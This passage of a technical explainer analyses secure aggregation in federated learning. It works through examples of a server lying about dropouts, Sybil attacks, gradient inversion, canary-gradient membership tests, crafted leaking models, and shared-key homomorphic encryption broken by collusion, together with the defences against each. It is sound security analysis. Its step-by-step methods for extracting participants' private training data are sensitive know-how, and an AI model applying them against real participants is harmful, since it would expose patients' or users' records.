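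With pairwise masks alone, even a semi-honest server could end up with A's update. Suppose A is slow. The server assumes that A has dropped out, collects shares of its private key from the others and removes the leftover masks. Then A's masked update arrives after all, and the server now knows every mask on it. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a second mask, which participant $u$ generates from a seed $b_u$ of its own. What $u$ sends for its update $x_u$ is

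$$y_u = x_u + \text{PRG}(b_u) + \sum_{v > u} \text{PRG}(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v < u} \text{PRG}(s_{u,v}) \pmod R$$

where PRG is the pseudorandom generator and the participants are in some agreed order. Each participant also splits $b_u$ into shares and distributes them.

To unmask the sum, the server must now ask the other participants for shares of each dropped participant's private key and shares of each surviving participant's seed $b_u$. An honest participant never reveals both kinds of share for the same participant, so the update of a slow hospital A would remain hidden behind its second mask.

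For the single weight in the earlier example, with $R = 100$ and invented masks, the hospitals might send these values:

| Hospital | Update | Pairwise masks, combined | Second mask | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 49 | 29 | 86 |
| B | −3 | 36 | 54 | 87 |
| C | 6 | 52 | 11 | 69 |
| D | 3 | 87 | 65 | 55 |
| E | −4 | 76 | 42 | 14 |

The values sent add up to 311, or 11 modulo 100. The pairwise masks cancel and the second masks add up to 201, or 1 modulo 100, so subtracting them leaves the correct total of 10. If A had dropped out before sending its 86, the server would recover A's private key, remove the pairwise masks left uncancelled and get 2, the sum of the other four updates.

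The whole protocol runs in this order:

| Round | What each participant does | What the malicious variant adds |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Sends two public keys, one for masks and one for encrypting shares | Signs both keys |
| Shares | Sends encrypted shares of its private masking key and its seed | Checks the signatures on the other participants' keys |
| Masked updates | Sends $y_u$ | Nothing |
| Consistency | Nothing | Signs the list of survivors and checks the others' signatures |
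| Unmasking | Sends one share for every other participant, of the key or of the seed, and one of its own seed | Nothing |

*SoK* (2026), a survey of cryptographic methods for collaborative learning, explains that protocols built on this design need the extra rounds because participants can drop out after sharing their masks.

### What the semi-honest proof assumes

For the semi-honest variant, Bonawitz and colleagues prove that the server and any group of fewer than $t$ participants learn only their own inputs and the sum of the other survivors' updates. Five hospitals may therefore choose $t = 2$ if they expect the server to collude with at most one of them. This low threshold lets the round succeed even if three hospitals drop out.

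The proof builds a simulator in small steps. Starting from the real messages, it replaces the encrypted shares with encryptions of zero, then the masks with truly random numbers, and finally the masked updates with random numbers that have the right sum. No efficient program can detect any of these changes. But the argument works only if the corrupted parties hold fewer than $t$ shares of any secret that must stay hidden. This condition holds if everybody receives the same list of survivors, because the honest participants then all send the same kind of share for A. The theorem assumes a single list of survivors per round, so it does not cover a run in which B and D receive different lists.

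### A lie about one hospital

Suppose all five hospitals have sent their masked updates and the threshold is $t = 2$. The server tells B and C that A dropped out, but tells D and E that A survived. So B and C each send a share of A's private key, and D and E each send a share of A's seed. Two shares are enough for either secret, so the server recovers both. It computes A's pairwise masks from the private key and the other hospitals' public keys, and the second mask from the seed. It then removes these masks from A's masked update and gets 86 − 49 − 29 = 8, which is A's actual update.

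B and C saw what they would have seen if A's connection had failed, and D and E saw an ordinary round without dropouts. The server can still compute the correct total and publish the correct model, so the attack leaves no trace in the result.

The server can even read all five updates in one round. It tells A that B and C dropped out, B that C and D did, C that D and E did, D that E and A did, and E that A and B did. Each hospital is then reported as dropped in two of the five messages and as present in the other three, so the server receives two shares of that hospital's key and three of its seed.

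Later designs face the same danger. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a recovery step for dropouts and points out that a malicious server could falsely list honest, surviving participants as dropouts.

### Why a higher threshold is not enough

With $t = 3$ the server can no longer recover both of A's secrets, because that would take six shares and each of the five hospitals sends only one share for A. It can still obtain a sum over fewer hospitals than the threshold should allow. To do this, it sends out the following lists, each of which names at least three survivors and includes the hospital that receives it:

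| Hospital | Told that these dropped out | Sends key shares for | Sends seed shares for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, D | C, D | A, B, E |
| B | E | E | A, B, C, D |
| C | D, E | D, E | A, B, C |
| D | C, E | C, E | A, B, D |
| E | C, D | C, D | A, B, E |

The server now has three shares each of the private keys of C, D and E, and five each of the seeds of A and B. It has only two shares each of the seeds of C, D and E, so their updates stay hidden. But it can remove the second masks of A and B, 29 and 54, from the values they sent, 86 and 87. With the keys of C, D and E, it can also remove the masks that A and B share with those three hospitals. The mask between A and B cancels when the server adds the two values. The result is 5, the sum of A's 8 and B's −3.

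An honest server with $t = 3$ would never see a sum of fewer than three updates, so one colluding hospital could not isolate another's update. After this lie, B and the server together can work out A's update by subtracting B's from the sum.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, describe an earlier version of the protocol that has no consistency round and relies on the threshold alone. They require a threshold of two-thirds of the participants if the server may tell participants different things about who dropped out, and four-fifths if it can also read the memory of some participants. For five hospitals, two-thirds rounds up to $t = 4$. With $t = 3$, each list can omit two hospitals, so the server can collect up to ten key shares, enough for three keys. With $t = 4$, each list can omit only one, so the server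 gets at most five key shares, enough for one key, and the smallest sum it can unmask covers four hospitals.

### Signing the list of survivors

In the malicious variant of 2017, each participant signs the list of survivors it received and sends the signature to the server, which forwards it to the others. A participant takes part in the unmasking only if it sees at least $t$ valid signatures on exactly the list it received. This stops the attack with $t = 3$. A and E received the same list, so that list has two signatures, and each of the other lists has one. No list reaches three signatures, so every hospital aborts before sending any shares for unmasking.

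The signed round does not stop the attack with $t = 2$. B and C have both signed a list without A, D and E have both signed a list with A, and two signatures are enough. The protocol needs the signatures and a sufficiently high threshold together. For $n$ participants of whom $c$ are corrupted and may collude with the server, Bonawitz and colleagues give the condition

$$2t > n + c$$

The condition follows from counting signatures. To get two different lists past the check, the server needs $t$ signatures on each, or $2t$ in total. Each of the $n - c$ honest participants signs only one list, but the $c$ corrupted ones can sign both, so at most $(n - c) + 2c = n + c$ signatures are available. If $2t > n + c$, the two lists cannot both pass.

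With five hospitals and $t = 3$, a single corrupted member breaks the condition. If E colludes with the server, the server can tell A and B that A survived, and C and D that A dropped out. E signs both lists, so each list has three signatures. A, B and E then supply three shares of A's seed, while C, D and E supply three shares of A's key.

If the condition holds, the server learns at most a sum that includes at least $t - c$ honest participants. Five hospitals therefore have these options:

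| Hospitals that may collude with the server | Smallest threshold $t$ | Dropouts the round can survive | Honest updates in the sum, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Protection against collusion thus makes the protocol more fragile, though this matters less when a round has many phones. In a round of 1,000 phones with a threshold of 667, up to 333 phones can collude with the server and up to 333 can drop out, and the sum still contains at least 334 honest updates. If no phone colludes, a threshold of 501 is enough, but the 2016 version without signed lists still needs 667.

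The malicious-security proof also treats a hash function as if it returned truly random values, an idealisation the semi-honest proof does not need. The simulator must send forged masked updates before the server decides who drops out, so it does not yet know which sum they must match. The idealised hash function lets it adjust the masks afterwards.

### Fake participants

Signatures are useful only if hospital A knows whose they are. Suppose the server never connects A with the real hospitals, but invents four others and generates keys for them. It then runs a correct round with A and the invented hospitals. Because it knows four of the five inputs, it can subtract them from the sum to get A's update. The server can do the same to B, C, D and E in separate runs. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants. No threshold prevents it, because the signatures and shares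 that A receives from the invented hospitals are valid.

The malicious variant therefore assumes a public-key infrastructure, a directory that links each participant's identity to a public key for checking their signatures. Participants register their own keys, and nobody else can register a key in their name. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a malicious server then cannot read, alter or invent messages between participants. It can only withhold messages and lie about who has dropped out, and the signed lists deal with those lies. Instead of relying on the directory, participants can assume that the server is honest only when it passes on their public keys at the start.

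The 2016 version takes this second route because phones usually have no way to authenticate each other. Bonawitz and colleagues called attacks in which the server puts itself between the phones "essentially inevitable" in this setting, but argued that little trust was still required. The code for exchanging keys is short, so outsiders could audit it or a third party could run it. An attacker who breaks into the server after the exchange gains nothing from the keys and messages stored there.

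A directory must also control who may register. If the server's operator can register 700 phones of its own, their signatures and directory entries are valid, but all 700 count towards $c$. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate. Five hospitals can solve this easily because they know who the members are and can put everyone's public key in the contract. It is much harder for an app with millions of anonymous users, especially if the company that runs the server also decides which accounts are real.

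### Does a malicious server always win?

*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) generalizes the Sybil attack, arguing that no secure aggregation protocol is secure against a malicious server without a trusted third party. Gilbert reasons that if the server selects the participants and carries their messages, it can make every participant other than A one that it controls. The protocol would then have to be secure for two parties, A and the server, which is impossible for a sum because the server can subtract its own input to get A's.

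This is correct for participants who have no means of recognising each other. *Secure Computation Without Authentication* (Barak, Canetti and colleagues, 2005) had already proved the more precise result that, in such networks, an adversary that controls all messages can always divide the honest parties into separate groups and run a separate computation with each group, playing the part of everyone outside it. The paper also gives protocols that limit the adversary to this attack. Each party first sends everyone a public key for checking its signatures, then signs the complete list of keys it has received. Two honest parties who hold each other's real keys continue only if their lists match, so the groups cannot overlap or change later.

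That guarantee is of little use for adding up updates, since a group may consist of hospital A alone. But the result shows that the problem comes from the lack of authentication. In the proof, Gilbert equates this with the lack of a trusted third party, but hospitals that exchange keys at a meeting have authentication without one. The server may still carry all their messages, but it cannot pose as B, so the step that reduces five parties to two no longer works. Phone owners who never meet need somebody to vouch for their keys, so Gilbert's claim fairly describes their case.

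Gilbert goes further and doubts that a trusted third party would make secure aggregation reliable, because the server could still lie about dropouts. In one attack in the thesis, the server registers many fake participants and then disconnects honest ones until the fakes are in the majority. The condition $2t > n + c$ prevents the fakes from gaining a majority if there are at most $c$ of them. With ten participants, three of them fake, $t$ must be at least 7. If the server disconnects three honest participants, four of the remaining seven are honest, and if it disconnects a fourth, the round ends. Gilbert's attack assumes that the server controls the vast majority of registered identities, which the theorem excludes. The attack is a good argument for strict registration but does not refute the proof. Gilbert's statement that the Google protocol requires a semi-honest server is wrong for the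 malicious variant, though that variant does need the trustworthy directory that Gilbert also mentions.

Gilbert also objects that a third party who deserved this trust could send out the masks itself, which would make much of the cryptography unnecessary. But sending out masks requires much more trust than running a directory. A party that sends out masks knows all of them, and could expose every update by passing its records to the server. A directory holds only public keys, so it has no secrets to pass on and could help the server only by registering false participants or keys.

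Gilbert proposes giving up secure aggregation and having each participant add random noise to its model weights. Most of the noise cancels out when the weights are averaged. In tests on a standard set of small images, ten participants were enough for some level of noise to make the individual models useless without compromising the accuracy of the combined one. Noise of at most 0.05 per weight prevented a known attack from reconstructing a training image even after 1,000 steps. This defence needs no trust in the server, but the evidence for it is that known attacks failed, which is much weaker than a proof. It also works better for large groups. Averaging over 1,000 participants reduces the typical size of the noise to about 3% of what each one added, whereas averaging over five hospitals reduces it only to 45%.

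### Wrong sums and failed rounds

Bonawitz and colleagues prove only that the malicious variant keeps honest participants' updates private. They do not guarantee that the server will get a sum or that the sum will be correct, and one corrupted participant can make it wrong or stop the server from getting it.

A single wrong share can ruin the sum, as the example with shares on a straight line shows. The secret was 20, and the shares of B and C were 34 and 41. If C reports 42 instead, the server draws a line through the wrong point and recovers 18. The pseudorandom generator turns 18 into a mask unrelated to the correct one, so the sum is meaningless. With a third share, the server could detect the error because the three points would not lie on a line, but it could not tell that C was the cause. A corrupted participant can also end the protocol by sending malformed messages in an earlier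 round that make enough honest participants abort. Bonawitz and colleagues say that assigning blame for such behaviour is subtle and often requires several more rounds, and they leave it to future work.

Participants can also follow every step of the protocol but submit a false update. The server can detect an absurd total and repeat the round with other phones, but Bonawitz and colleagues admit that it may miss a participant who merely doubles its true values. They considered making participants prove that their inputs were within an allowed range, but estimated that even one such proof would require more resources than the whole protocol, using the best methods they knew of in 2017.

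Participants can also attack the protocol by dropping out on purpose. For each missing participant, the server has to recompute the masks shared with every remaining one. In tests of the semi-honest variant with 1,000 participants, the server needed about 5 seconds of computing when nobody dropped out and almost 7 minutes when 30% did. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* that malicious participants could exploit this to slow the system down.

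The privacy guarantee covers only one sum at a time, and *Flamingo* (2023), which presents a protocol for many rounds, criticises earlier designs for this. Even within a single round, the proof takes the updates as given. The hospitals compute those updates from the model the server sends them, and the proof does not restrict which model each hospital receives.

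## What can a server learn by sending participants altered models?

By choosing which model each hospital trains, the server can make the secure sum equal a single hospital's update, even if the aggregation protocol is flawless. The server then learns whatever that update reveals about the hospital's records. How much an update reveals is also a question when every party follows the rules.

### Reconstruction by parties that follow the rules

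Gradient inversion means reconstructing training data from an update. In the easiest case, hospital A computes its update from one scan, and the model begins with a layer that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The gradient for each weight is then the pixel's value times an error signal, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal, so dividing the first by the second gives the pixel's value. If two weights have gradients of 6 and 10 and the bias has a gradient of 2, the pixels were 3 and 5. With several scans, this division gives only a weighted average of them. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, add that common image models have such layers near the end, where the division recovers an intermediate representation instead of pixels.

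The more general method is a search. The attacker starts with random data $D'$ and adjusts it until it produces nearly the same gradient as the real data $D$:

$$\min_{D'} \; d\big(\nabla F(D'), \nabla F(D)\big) + \alpha\, r(D')$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart the two gradients are, and $r$, with weight $\alpha$, penalises implausible data such as images full of static.

For images, this search works less well than early demonstrations suggested. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that a semi-honest server is unlikely to succeed with it against modern, performance-optimised models, even if the update comes from a single image. *ARES* (2026) reports that passive attacks are usually limited to batches of fewer than 64 records, where a batch is the set of records a participant uses for one training step. The 2025 paper's negative finding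 applies only to the search method. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that subtracts each recovered record's contribution from the gradient, which can make further records recoverable.

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, tested how well a rule-following server could recover text. Their attack on the language model GPT-J-6B used the combined gradient of 16 film reviews and scored 76 out of 100 for overlap with the original word sequences, compared with 32 for the best earlier attack. It still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, and it also worked under federated averaging. But this server sees each participant's update separately. Secure aggregation would show it only the sum, which should make recovery harder.

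The sum can also leak data, both to the server and to other participants. In November 2026, *80% чужих текстов удалось прочитать без доступа к оригиналам* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, reported that researchers had recovered up to 80.2% of private sentences word for word from federated averaging. The article describes the attacker as a malicious client. So does the abstract of the underlying paper, *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026), but the paper's threat model assumes an honest-but-curious (semi-honest) client.

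Suppose hospital E is the attacker. E has the shared model from before and after the round, so it can subtract one from the other to get the average update, and then remove its own contribution. For the weight in the earlier example, this gives 10 − (−4) = 14 for A, B, C and D together. No aggregation protocol can prevent this. In many language models, E can also see which tokens (words or parts of words) the others trained on, because each token has its own row of weights and only the rows of those tokens change. E assembles candidate sentences from these tokens, computes the gradient each would produce, and keeps the sentences whose gradients it finds in the sum. After subtracting those gradients, it can detect sentences with weaker traces, and it repeats this until it finds no more.

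In one test, four participants contributed 32 short texts each, taken from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 texts exactly, and seven further passes recovered another 49. With 512 texts in the sum, the rate fell to about 40%, and it approached zero as the amount of text grew further. The attack is therefore a greater threat to a small consortium than to a round with thousands of phones. It is fully effective only on one family of language models, whose layers process their input in two parallel branches. Shrikanth and colleagues claim 100% precision, meaning that every sentence the attacker reports is real, but in a test with texts of up to 96 tokens, only two thirds of the reported sentences were real.

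### One normal model and four dead ones

A server that deviates from the protocol can learn much more than one that follows it. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes a server that sends different models to different participants in the same round. In the first attack, gradient suppression, the target receives the normal model, and everyone else receives a model that produces an update of zero regardless of the data they train it on.

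The attack uses ReLU, a common neural network component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with weight $w$ and bias $b$ turns an input $x$ into $\text{ReLU}(wx + b)$. If the server sets $w = 0$ and $b = -1$, the output is zero for every $x$, and it stays zero if $w$ or $b$ changes slightly. Small changes therefore don't affect the model's error, so the gradient is zero and training leaves $w$ and $b$ unchanged. Engineers call this a "dying ReLU", and it sometimes happens by accident. Depending on the model's design, disabling the first layer may be enough. The method usually fails to zero the gradient for one small set of weights at the very end of the model, but Pasquini and colleagues found that reconstruction works without those weights' gradient.

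If the server targets hospital A, the example weight produces these numbers:

| Hospital | Model received | Update in an honest round | Update under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal | 8 | 8 |
| B | Altered | −3 | 0 |
| C | Altered | 6 | 0 |
| D | Altered | 3 | 0 |
| E | Altered | −4 | 0 |
| Secure sum | | 10 | 8 |

The masks cancel as usual, all signatures are valid and nobody drops out. The server receives a total of 8, which is A's update. Adding participants whose updates are also zero would not protect A, because the total would stay the same. In systems where participants send their complete new weights instead of the changes, the server can subtract the four altered models from the total to get A's weights. It knows those four models because training did not change them.

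The server still has to apply gradient inversion to A's update, with the limits described above. Pasquini and colleagues show images reconstructed this way, and they note that the server could also send A a model designed to leak more. Recovering the complete updates of all five hospitals takes five rounds, and the server can spread them among rounds in which it follows the protocol.

Without secure aggregation, a malicious server receives all five updates in every round just by following the protocol. With it, the server has to send out altered models to learn individual updates, and the hospitals can keep those models as evidence. Pasquini and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that secure aggregation gives participants no additional security against such a server.

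### Why a perfect protocol does not help

The attack would work just as well if a trusted party did the adding. A would privately send that party 8, the others would send 0, and the party would correctly report 8. A real protocol that reveals only the 8 therefore satisfies the definition of security. Pasquini and colleagues use the same threat model as the malicious variant of Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, including the directory of public keys. Their attack needs no colluding participants, and it does not contradict the proof for that variant.

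The proof assumes that the adversary has no control over what honest parties put into the protocol. Both the semi-honest and the malicious definition make this assumption, since they compare the real and the ideal world for the same honest inputs. In federated learning, hospital $k$ computes its input from its data $D_k$ and from the model $w^{(k)}$ that it received:

$$u_k = \text{train}\big(w^{(k)}, D_k\big)$$

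The server chooses the model $w^{(k)}$, so it influences every honest participant's input. A security proof for the whole training process would need an ideal world that also specifies how participants receive their model. Leaving this out is harmless if the server is semi-honest, because such a server sends everyone the correct model.

### A question about one patient

Every participant except the victim can easily notice gradient suppression. B, C, D and E can see that training changed nothing, which almost never happens by chance. If they then refuse to send anything, the server has only A's masked update and too few participants to unmask it. A received the normal model, so its privacy depends on the others noticing the attack and refusing to take part.

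Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a second attack, the canary gradient, which suppresses only a tiny part of the update. Suppose the server wants to know whether hospital A trained on a particular patient's scan. It picks two of the model's parameters and trains A's copy so that these two have a non-zero gradient only if the scan is in A's batch. In the copies for B, C, D and E, it disables the same two parameters and leaves the rest of the model working. All five hospitals contribute to the rest of the summed update, but a non-zero value at either of these two positions must come from A.

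The experiments used three standard collections of small images and ResNet20, an image model in which two parameters make up about 0.0007% of the total. The server needs other, similar images to teach the model what the target image does not look like. Pasquini and colleagues took these from a different collection than the participants' data, tried all six combinations, and repeated each test for 50 target images. The canary detected every target that was in the batch. Accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and stayed above 96% in the worst configuration.

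The errors were false alarms, mostly caused by images that looked like the target. The tests used each batch once with the target and once without it, so 99% accuracy with no misses implies a false alarm in about 2% of the batches without the target. A positive result is strong evidence if the server already had reason to think that the patient's scan was in the batch, but if the chance was only 1% beforehand, the result is right about one time in three. Even from a false alarm, the server learns that A probably holds a similar image. The server can also train the canary to react to a whole category, such as scans with a certain abnormality.

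B, C, D and E are unlikely to notice the two extra zero gradients, because many parameters in a trained network receive a zero gradient in any given round.

### Models built to leak

Another class of attacks alters the model so that the server can recover individual records from the update. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) and Carletti and colleagues review the best-known designs. Fowl and colleagues insert two extra layers near the start of the model. The neurons in the first layer all measure the same feature, such as the average brightness of a scan, but each has a different threshold. Suppose three neurons react to scans brighter than 20, 40 and 60, and the batch contains scans with brightness 30, 50 and 70. The first neuron's gradient combines all three scans, and the second's combines the two brighter ones. Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves only the darkest scan's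 contribution. Dividing the weight part of this difference by the bias part, as in the example with two pixels, gives the scan itself.

Boenisch and colleagues keep the existing layers and set "trap weights", which make a neuron likely to react to only one record in the batch. Wen and colleagues set most weights in the last layer to zero so that one record dominates the update.

In some attacks of this class, the server sends the same crafted model to all five hospitals and looks for records in the sum of their updates. Secure aggregation hides which hospital a record came from, but may not hide the record itself. Zhao and colleagues combine the two classes by giving each participant its own version of a crafted layer, which keeps the participants' contributions separate even after secure aggregation.

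Newer attacks avoid visible patterns in the weights. In SEER, by Garov and colleagues, the server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder that extracts one image from the gradient. Wang and Li explain why it succeeds more than 90% of the time even with batches of 512. An attacker who looks for an image within a fixed range of brightness succeeds only if exactly one image in the batch falls into that range, and with $M$ images and $M$ equally likely ranges, the probability is

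$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{M-1}$$

which approaches 37% as $M$ grows. SEER looks for the darkest image in the batch instead, and there is nearly always exactly one. For this it needs batch normalisation, a component that rescales each image's values using the average and spread of the whole batch.

### Making everyone train the same model

The hospitals can defend against model inconsistency directly by comparing the models they received. Each one computes a hash of its model, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, then signs it and sends it to the others through the server. They continue only if all the hashes match. As with the signed lists of survivors, the signatures help only if the hospitals know each other's public keys. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the check adds a round of messages unless the participants can combine it with the exchange of keys. The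 extra round is a burden for phones but hardly for five hospitals.

Their other proposal needs no extra round. Each pair of hospitals computes its mask from the shared seed and the model together, so the mask cancels only if both have the same model. Suppose A and B would both compute a mask of 23 in an honest round. During the attack, A still gets 23 from the normal model, but B gets 61 from the altered one. A adds 23, B subtracts 61, and −38 is left over. The same happens between A and every other hospital, so the server receives a meaningless total. This protects A even if nobody checks for an attack, though the hospitals can't tell from the failed round alone that the server cheated.

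For protocols without pairwise masks, *Armadillo* (2025) suggests a vote. Participants send their hashes to helpers who hold the shares needed for unmasking, and the helpers exclude everyone whose hash differs from the majority's. In the attack on A, the majority would hold the altered model, so the helpers would exclude A, which would still keep A's update out of the sum. *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) passes authentication codes for the model through several intermediate servers. This check works if at least one of these servers and two participants are honest.

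These checks establish only that the models are identical, so a server that sends the same crafted model to everyone passes them. The hospitals could prevent this by computing each new model themselves from the old model and the announced total, but they would then have to verify the total, because a server that can announce any total can still choose the model. The checks also don't suit asynchronous training, in which participants work at their own pace and the server combines updates from different versions of the model by design.

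### Noise and synthetic records

Participants can also add random noise to their updates before sending them. They cannot rely on the server to add it after aggregation, because a malicious server can leave it out. Adding noise worked against the semi-honest attacker of Shrikanth and colleagues. In the test with 128 texts, every noise level they tried reduced exact recovery from 100 texts to none, whereas limiting the size of the gradients had no effect. But that attacker could not alter the model. Wang and Li report that commonly used noise mechanisms have failed against SEER, in which the server designs the model for extraction.

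Strong noise from each participant makes the shared model less accurate, so some systems let each participant add only a little and rely on the total for protection. If five hospitals each add noise with a variance of 20, the sum has a variance of 100. If two of them collude with the server and add none, the variance protecting A falls to 60. Pasquini and colleagues also warn that under model inconsistency, anything the server can still extract from the noisy sum must come from the target.

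*Aegis* (2026), a defence for medical training, leaves the real records untouched and adds synthetic ones. In its experiments, a participant with batches of 64 real records also trained on 2,048 synthetic ones. A crafted layer can separate only as many records as it has thresholds, so the real records get mixed with synthetic ones. Each hospital needs a program that generates suitable records. A server operator who expects the defence could try a layer with more thresholds, although larger layers are easier to notice.

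### Can participants recognise an altered model?

Wang and Li argue that crafted models cannot be both highly effective and well hidden. The simplest version of Fowl's attack fails against standard software, which raises an error or ignores the surplus if a server sends layers that the participant's copy of the model lacks. SEER needs batch normalisation, which many modern models do not use and which often works badly in federated learning. Federated averaging also weakens such attacks because participants take many training steps, which overwrite the server's changes.

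These are good reasons to doubt that SEER would work in practice, but they are less convincing against canary gradients. Pasquini and colleagues deliberately removed batch normalisation from their test model, and they extended the attack to federated averaging. *ARES*, which appeared after Wang and Li's paper, also reports an attack on large batches that leaves the model's architecture unchanged.

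Carletti and colleagues ran the most extensive test of detection. In their method, each participant checks before training whether the neurons in a layer are suspiciously alike. It also compares the new model with the last one it trained, looking for a jump in the error on its own data or a collapse in the size of the gradients. In 22 configurations with 10 or 100 participants, these checks caught every altered model from SEER and three other attacks that leave the architecture unchanged.

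False alarms were rare in most configurations, but in the worst case, with ten participants, the checks flagged 34% of the honest rounds. More cautious settings lowered this to 4% and still caught nearly all attacks. At that rate, a training run of 200 rounds would have about eight false alarms, so a single alarm is a reason to skip a round and investigate, but not proof that the server cheated. The published procedure for some of the checks has the participant stop training and notify the server, but hospitals should notify each other instead, because the server is the suspect.

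The four attacks did not include gradient suppression or canary gradients. The check on gradient size should reveal gradient suppression to the hospitals that receive dead models. A canary changes the model's behaviour much less, and the server can train it into A's copy while preserving the model's accuracy on its normal task. An attacker who knows the checks could also train a model to pass them, and Carletti and colleagues did not test their thresholds against such an attacker.

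## Which designs used between organisations depend on every party behaving?

Instead of using pairwise masks, hospitals and banks often encrypt their updates, split them among several servers, or jointly train a model on different facts they hold about the same people. The security proofs for these designs mostly cover only semi-honest parties, and many also assume that parties don't collude. In some designs, the protocol's own steps or published experiments show that one party that breaks these assumptions exposes everyone else's data. Other designs also lack a proof against malicious parties, but nobody has demonstrated what such a party could gain.

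### One decryption key for every hospital

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add numbers without decrypting them. In a common arrangement, all five hospitals hold the same decryption key and the server holds none. Hospital A encrypts its 8, hospital B encrypts its −3, and so on. The server adds the five ciphertexts (encrypted numbers) and returns the result, which each hospital decrypts to get 10. The server does not learn the total, whereas a server that removes masks does. In *BatchCrypt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) consider this essential between organisations because no outsider should have access to the trained model.

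Zhang and colleagues' paper on BatchCrypt deals mainly with speed. In tests with nine participants, encryption made each training step 96 to 154 times as long. BatchCrypt packs many numbers into each ciphertext, which made training 23 to 93 times faster than in the standard version of FATE, an open-source framework from the Chinese bank WeBank. Before training, the server randomly picks one participant to generate the keys and send them to all the others. Zhang and colleagues assume the server is semi-honest.

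The arrangement fails if the server gives A's ciphertext to hospital E. E has the key, so it can read the 8. *Skefl* (Zhao, 2022) describes this attack, and *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) confirms that collusion between the server and any one participant breaks such a system. Neither party has to send a wrong message during training, so the design is insecure even against semi-honest parties if the server and one hospital pool what they know. If the server keeps the ciphertexts and E keeps the key, they can combine them years later and read every hospital's updates. An intruder who copies the server's archive and E's key can do the same.

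A malicious server may be able to learn a hospital's update without a partner. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues describe an optional step in which the hospitals report the decrypted result to the server, for instance at the end of training. The server could send A the correct sum, giving it no reason for suspicion, but send B, C, D and E the ciphertext of A's update instead. Those four would decrypt it, get 8 and report that value to the server. Without the reporting step, the server would learn nothing this way, but the four hospitals would still hold A's update without knowing it.

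Widely available software also uses a shared secret key. In FLARE, NVIDIA's framework for federated learning, *Source code for nvflare.lighter.impl.he* (2021) generates one set of keys and writes the secret key to every participant's folder but not to the server's. The current documentation, NVIDIA's *nvflare.lighter.impl.he module*, still lists this component. NVIDIA's *Federated Learning with Homomorphic Encryption*, about an earlier product, says that encryption can reduce the risk of data leakage from a malicious or compromised server, but this holds only if no participant helps the server. The article also reports about 20% more training time and messages about 15 times as large. IBM's *Applying homomorphic encryption for security and privacy* describes a system that generates new keys for each experiment, so a leaked key exposes at most one training run.

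FATE's *Federated Logistic Regression* describes a design in which a third party, the arbiter, holds the private key. The arbiter computes the gradients and can obtain the complete model weights, so a dishonest arbiter could pass the model to a competitor. FATE describes this design as less secure than the version without an arbiter, which it recommends where possible.

Research designs from 2025 and 2026 still use the shared key. Like BatchCrypt, *SenseCrypt* (2025) assumes that participants will not give their private keys to the server or to each other, but it offers a two-server variant for cases where they might. *Federated Learning* (2025) describes a hybrid that saves participants work by having each one encrypt its update with a fast conventional cipher and use homomorphic encryption only for the cipher's key. The design assumes that all participants are honest, and the paper acknowledges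 that a single malicious one could decrypt another's update.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* (Costa, Correia and colleagues, 2026) describes how E can read A's update. E intercepts A's message, uses the shared key to decrypt A's cipher key, and uses that to decrypt the update. The paper proposes that A either hide its cipher key behind a mask that only A and the server know, or wrap the encrypted cipher key in a further layer that only the server can remove. Both repairs preserved accuracy in tests with 12 participants and added little running time. They stop an eavesdropping hospital, but the server can still remove the added protection and pass the result to E, which can then decrypt the update. The paper excludes such collusion. It refers to malicious participants, but its threat model allows them only to intercept messages and otherwise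 requires them to follow the protocol.

### Keys that no single hospital holds

Threshold encryption removes the shared key. Each hospital $i$ picks its own secret $s_i$, and the decryption key is the sum of all five secrets, which nobody ever computes. The hospitals encrypt their updates with a joint public key. The server's encrypted total consists of two parts, $c_0$ and $c_1$, and to decrypt it each hospital publishes

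$$h_i = s_i\, c_1 + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is random noise. Adding the five values of $h_i$ to $c_0$ gives the total, scaled up by a known factor, plus some noise that rounding removes. E can no longer decrypt A's ciphertext for the server, because that would also take the secrets of the other hospitals.

The noise has to be large enough to hide the small random error in each ciphertext, because anyone who learns these errors exactly can compute the secret key with linear algebra. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues report that at a common security level the noise must be $2^{64}$ times as large as the errors, which can easily double the amount of data that participants send.

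In a proposed multi-key scheme, each hospital encrypts its update with its own secret key and stores the error it used. The hospitals can then cancel the errors when they decrypt the total together, so a small amount of fresh noise is enough. However, the scheme can only compute averages and similar sums. The proof covers a semi-honest server that colludes with all participants but one.

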